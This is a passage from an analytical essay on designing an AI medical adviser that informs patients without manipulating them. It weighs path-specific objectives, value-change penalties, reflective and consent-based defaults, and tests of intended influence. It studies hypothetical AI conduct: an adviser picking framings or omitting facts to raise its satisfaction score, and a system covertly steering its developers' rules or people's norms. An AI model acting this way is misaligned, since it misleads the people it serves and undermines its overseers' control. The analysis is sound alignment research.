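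The test works when one persuasive message stands out among many ordinary ones. Here the adviser has two wordings. One produces a self in the 25 patients that wants surgery, and the other produces a self that wants the drug, so with equal weights there is no majority. Adding the third wording would create a majority for surgery. The comment acknowledges that the result can depend on how much weight each action gets. Its example is an experience that would make someone care more about cats relative to dogs, when no available experience would do the opposite. Giving equal weight to having and not having that experience would probably move the person halfway.

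### Facts that change what people want

Several of these designs remove the adviser's reason to steer patients, but they also remove its reason to warn the woman with the clotting disorder. The natural fix is to count the effect of the information in a message and ignore the effect of its framing. The designers would work out what each patient would decide if she were given the facts in the adviser's message in the default wording. The warning is then worth 0.4 again, and the two wordings still tie because they contain the same facts.

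This is probably the best version of a path-specific objective for an adviser, but it lets the adviser choose which facts to mention. Suppose surgical patients stay in a quieter ward, and saying so leads 10 more patients in 100 to choose the operation, which raises the score from 0.82 to 0.86. Suppose also that recovery takes three months, and saying so leads 10 fewer to choose it, which lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.78. The adviser will mention the ward and leave out the recovery. To prevent this, the designers would have to decide which facts every patient hears.

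Someone might accept this kind of influence as long as it changes only what patients believe and not their values. Max Harms, who works on AI systems that people can correct and shut down, has proposed a rule meant to protect values. It would penalise an AI system for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms offered the rule as a stopgap because he had no formal way to tell good counsel from manipulation, and he acknowledged that it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

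Byrnes thinks that Harms understated how bad the stopgap is, because even true statements can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he does worry about an AI system warping his values by telling him a series of facts. But he meant the penalty to apply only to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An assistant could change his plan to visit a shop by telling him that it is closed, but it could not tell him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs and so change how much he cares about them.

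Harms gives another example from his drive home. He had planned to go through a small town, learned that an accident had closed the road, and took a detour. The news changed his plan, but not how he judged the possible outcomes. After this reply, Byrnes edited the post to say that his objection might be overstated. He still doesn't see how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies, which would have motivations loosely modelled on those of the human brain.

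Harms's distinction works well in the case of the clotting disorder. The patient wants to live and to be comfortable, and the warning changes only how she plans to do that, so a penalty on changes to her values would leave the adviser free to warn her.

Penalizing an adviser for changing patients' terminal values would still leave it free to choose how to frame the facts. Survival rates and death rates give patients the same information. Switching from one to the other changes the decision, but it needn't change how much patients care about living or about comfort. An adviser rewarded for satisfaction, minus this penalty, would still score 0.92 for survival rates and 0.82 for death rates.

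The word "die" may change a patient's values for a while by making death weigh more heavily. If so, both wordings may change her values, and the penalty must compare her values under each wording with what they would have been if the adviser had done nothing. The designers must then look for a neutral default again.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed or only her plans. Someone who gives up pork after hearing how pigs live may have come to care about pigs, or she may have cared about suffering all along and learned that pigs suffer. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but Harms's penalty applies only in the first. He also makes an exception for stories that offset some other pressure, to keep the person closer to how she would have been without the AI system. An assistant might therefore tell her about pigs if advertisements were making her care less about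 them.

### What the person would conclude on reflection

Byrnes considers another default, the conclusion the person would eventually reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI system would be giving counsel if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away from it. This standard doesn't need a neutral wording. If one of the 25 patients would choose the drug on reflection, death rates are the right figures to give her.

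Byrnes doubts whether such reflection has a definite result. Infinite time to reflect might drive a person mad, and some people might never reach true beliefs. Patients whose choice depends on the wording are a difficult case for this standard, because they already understand that the two figures are equivalent, and more thought may not make either one feel like the right way to look at the decision. Byrnes also has no idea how to train an AI system to aim for something so abstract.

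A comment on the post suggests starting from what the person trusts now. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their wants as legitimate. Ideally, people trust their future opinions except when they expect to be drunk, deceived or forgetful. A designer could ask a patient in advance whether she would trust the decision she would make after hearing only survival rates. If she knows about the framing effect, she may well trust it no more than the decision she would make after hearing only death rates. The test detects the adviser's influence but doesn't show what the adviser should say instead.

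### An explainer has to aim at something

Designers could require that the AI system have no stake in what the person ends up wanting, instead of trying to sort good influence from bad. The system would supply relevant information, and its score would not depend on where that information led the person. Byrnes grants that this approach fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation and has a lot going for it, but he rejects it because he wants future AI systems to discover important and unfamiliar truths and explain them to people.

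Byrnes argues that explaining a difficult idea well requires caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer way to put the point, which means searching for words that will produce a particular belief. Since beliefs and wants influence each other, the explainer is also partly searching for words that will change what the listener wants. Byrnes would like AI systems to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who won't let a misunderstanding pass.

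A reply in the comments separates understanding an argument from accepting its conclusion. The AI system would try to make sure people fully understood the evidence it had found. If they understood it and still dismissed it because of a prior conviction, the system would not try to bypass that conviction.

Suppose the medical adviser's designers test patients on the relevant facts after the conversation and reward the adviser for correct answers, whatever treatment the patients choose. A patient who hasn't heard about her clotting disorder will fail the question about it, so the adviser has a reason to warn her. In Macchi and Zulato's experiment, where some students misread the death figures, an adviser rewarded this way would look for clearer figures to correct the false belief, whichever treatment the students then preferred. This seems to answer much of Byrnes's objection, because the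 adviser searches hard for a good explanation but gains nothing from the verdict.

The test doesn't resolve the case of the 25 patients, who understand the figures and would pass after either wording. The designers also have to write the test's questions. If they ask about the quiet ward but not the three months of recovery, the adviser will teach patients about the ward, and more of them will choose the operation.

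The explainer may also be wrong. As another comment on the post points out, a well-meaning believer in a conspiracy theory also wants listeners to understand, notices their confusion and works hard to clear it up. Explainers may find it hard to know whether they are right. An adviser that tests patients on its own mistaken facts would have the same problem.

Another suggestion from the comments is that an AI system could sometimes act on a concern about the result, provided it did so openly and with arguments people could follow. The example is a system that helps its developers write the rules for its own behaviour. If it thinks a rule will turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining why, rather than frame the discussion so that the developers choose a different rule.

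The adviser could likewise recommend the operation and give its reasons. An open recommendation may influence more patients than the choice between survival and death rates. But a patient can question a recommendation, discount it or ask another doctor, and she can't easily do this with a framing effect she hasn't noticed. The adviser would need some basis for its recommendation, and reported satisfaction may reflect the comfort of the ward rather than the merits of the operation. It would also still have to choose how to word the figures.

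Patients could choose the figures themselves. One commenter argues that people can consent to influence, and that it then counts as guidance, therapy or coaching. Another replies that quite a few people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. In consenting, they predicted that they would be glad of the change, and such predictions can be wrong. Consent still seems a reasonable way to choose between two true figures, because it at least leaves the choice to the person who will have the treatment.

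### Foreseen and intended influence

An adviser with a path-specific objective and a small reward for brevity may send exactly the same messages as the original adviser. Its defenders can say that it only foresees its effect on patients' decisions, while the original adviser intends that effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe their method in these terms.

The formal tests of intention agree with them. One test is whether giving death rates would score at least as well as giving survival rates if patients were certain to decide as they do after hearing survival rates. For the original adviser, both would then score 0.92, so it intends to influence the decision. With the path-specific objective and the 0.01 bonus for brevity, death rates score 0.82 and survival rates score 0.83. Guaranteeing the decision changes neither score, so the adviser prefers survival rates only because they are shorter.

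Carey's reverse test checks whether survival rates would lose their advantage if patients decided as they do after hearing death rates. The original adviser's score would fall to 0.82, so its influence counts as intentional. The redesigned adviser would keep its score of 0.83. Carey also makes explicit that the alternative must score worse to begin with. Without the reward for brevity, the two wordings tie, so an adviser that happens to use survival rates does not intend to influence the decision.

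Suppose the adviser has a thousand wordings, and the share of patients who choose the operation ranges evenly from 30% to 95% depending on which one it uses. The original adviser will find the wording that gets 95%. An adviser that looks for the shortest wording will on average get a share near the middle of the range, as long as shorter wordings aren't also more persuasive. When there are more ways to influence a patient, it matters more that the adviser isn't searching for the strongest one.

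The two advisers also respond differently when patients' reactions change. If the reactions swapped, so that death rates led 80% of patients to choose the operation and survival rates led 55%, the original adviser would switch to death rates, but the redesigned one would keep giving survival rates because that wording would still be one word shorter.

### An adviser that predicts perfectly

The tests of intention depend on why the adviser prefers a wording, so their result is the same however accurate the adviser's predictions are. It is less clear that this result should reassure anyone.

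The case for tolerating unintended influence depends on stability, meaning that such influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate or that already withstand competing pressures. A patient's decision may have neither protection, because she makes it once, perhaps after a single conversation. In this example, the decision is unstable by construction because every available wording changes it for someone.

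We also usually excuse side effects partly because the person who caused them was uncertain about them. A doctor who hands out a leaflet without knowing how a particular patient will react has done nothing unusual. But if the doctor knows that a shorter leaflet will lead the patient to have an operation she would otherwise refuse, using it is much harder to excuse, even if the only reason is to save a line of print. An adviser that predicts perfectly always knows how its wording will affect the decision, so it can never use uncertainty as an excuse.

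On the other hand, the adviser can't avoid deciding for these patients. Whatever it says to one of the 25 settles her treatment, and it knows the result in advance. We can't fairly object to its influencing her, only to how it picks the wording. A difference of one word is a poor reason for choosing someone's treatment, and her own request for particular figures would be a better reason.

Byrnes's deeper objection is that the idea of manipulation may stop making sense once people can be predicted well enough. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated the other person. In Byrnes's view, this treats a person's will as the start of the chain of causes. But people's decisions, and even their deepest desires, have causes in their biology and surroundings. The better one can model a person, the less sense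 it makes to ask whether an action came from her or from whatever influenced her. Byrnes suspects that as AI systems become more capable, they will come to model people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks thinks about them, without wondering whether the rocks are expressing themselves.

Some of the replies propose definitions of manipulation that don't depend on free will. In one, a person manipulates another by telling falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead to false beliefs, and so to actions that serve the manipulator's preferences. This definition still works when the manipulator predicts perfectly, but it doesn't count the medical adviser as a manipulator, because the adviser's patients have no false beliefs. Another reply draws on control theory, where a system controls for something if it acts to reduce the gap between that thing and a target. A thermostat controls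 for temperature in this sense, though neither it nor the room needs free will.

The distinction between intended and foreseen influence can rest on the same basis. The imagined swap of patients' reactions shows that the original adviser steers patients toward operations and the redesigned one does not. The advisers would behave differently in the swapped circumstances whether they predict patients roughly or perfectly. Byrnes may be right that our everyday idea of manipulation is confused, but the designers don't need that idea to run the test.

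It would be unwise to rely on the adviser's own idea of manipulation. Byrnes observes that people who are good at changing what others want mostly use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership. He worries that an AI system with its own goal and an aversion to manipulating people would do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards its goal while classing this as helpful advice. Swapping the reactions doesn't depend on what the adviser calls its behaviour.

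The swap tests only the adviser, but its designers can also foresee how a wording will affect patients. If a hospital earns more from operations and knows that stating survival rates takes fewer words, it can reward the adviser for brevity. The adviser will then state survival rates, and 80% of patients will choose the operation, but the adviser will still pass every test of intention.
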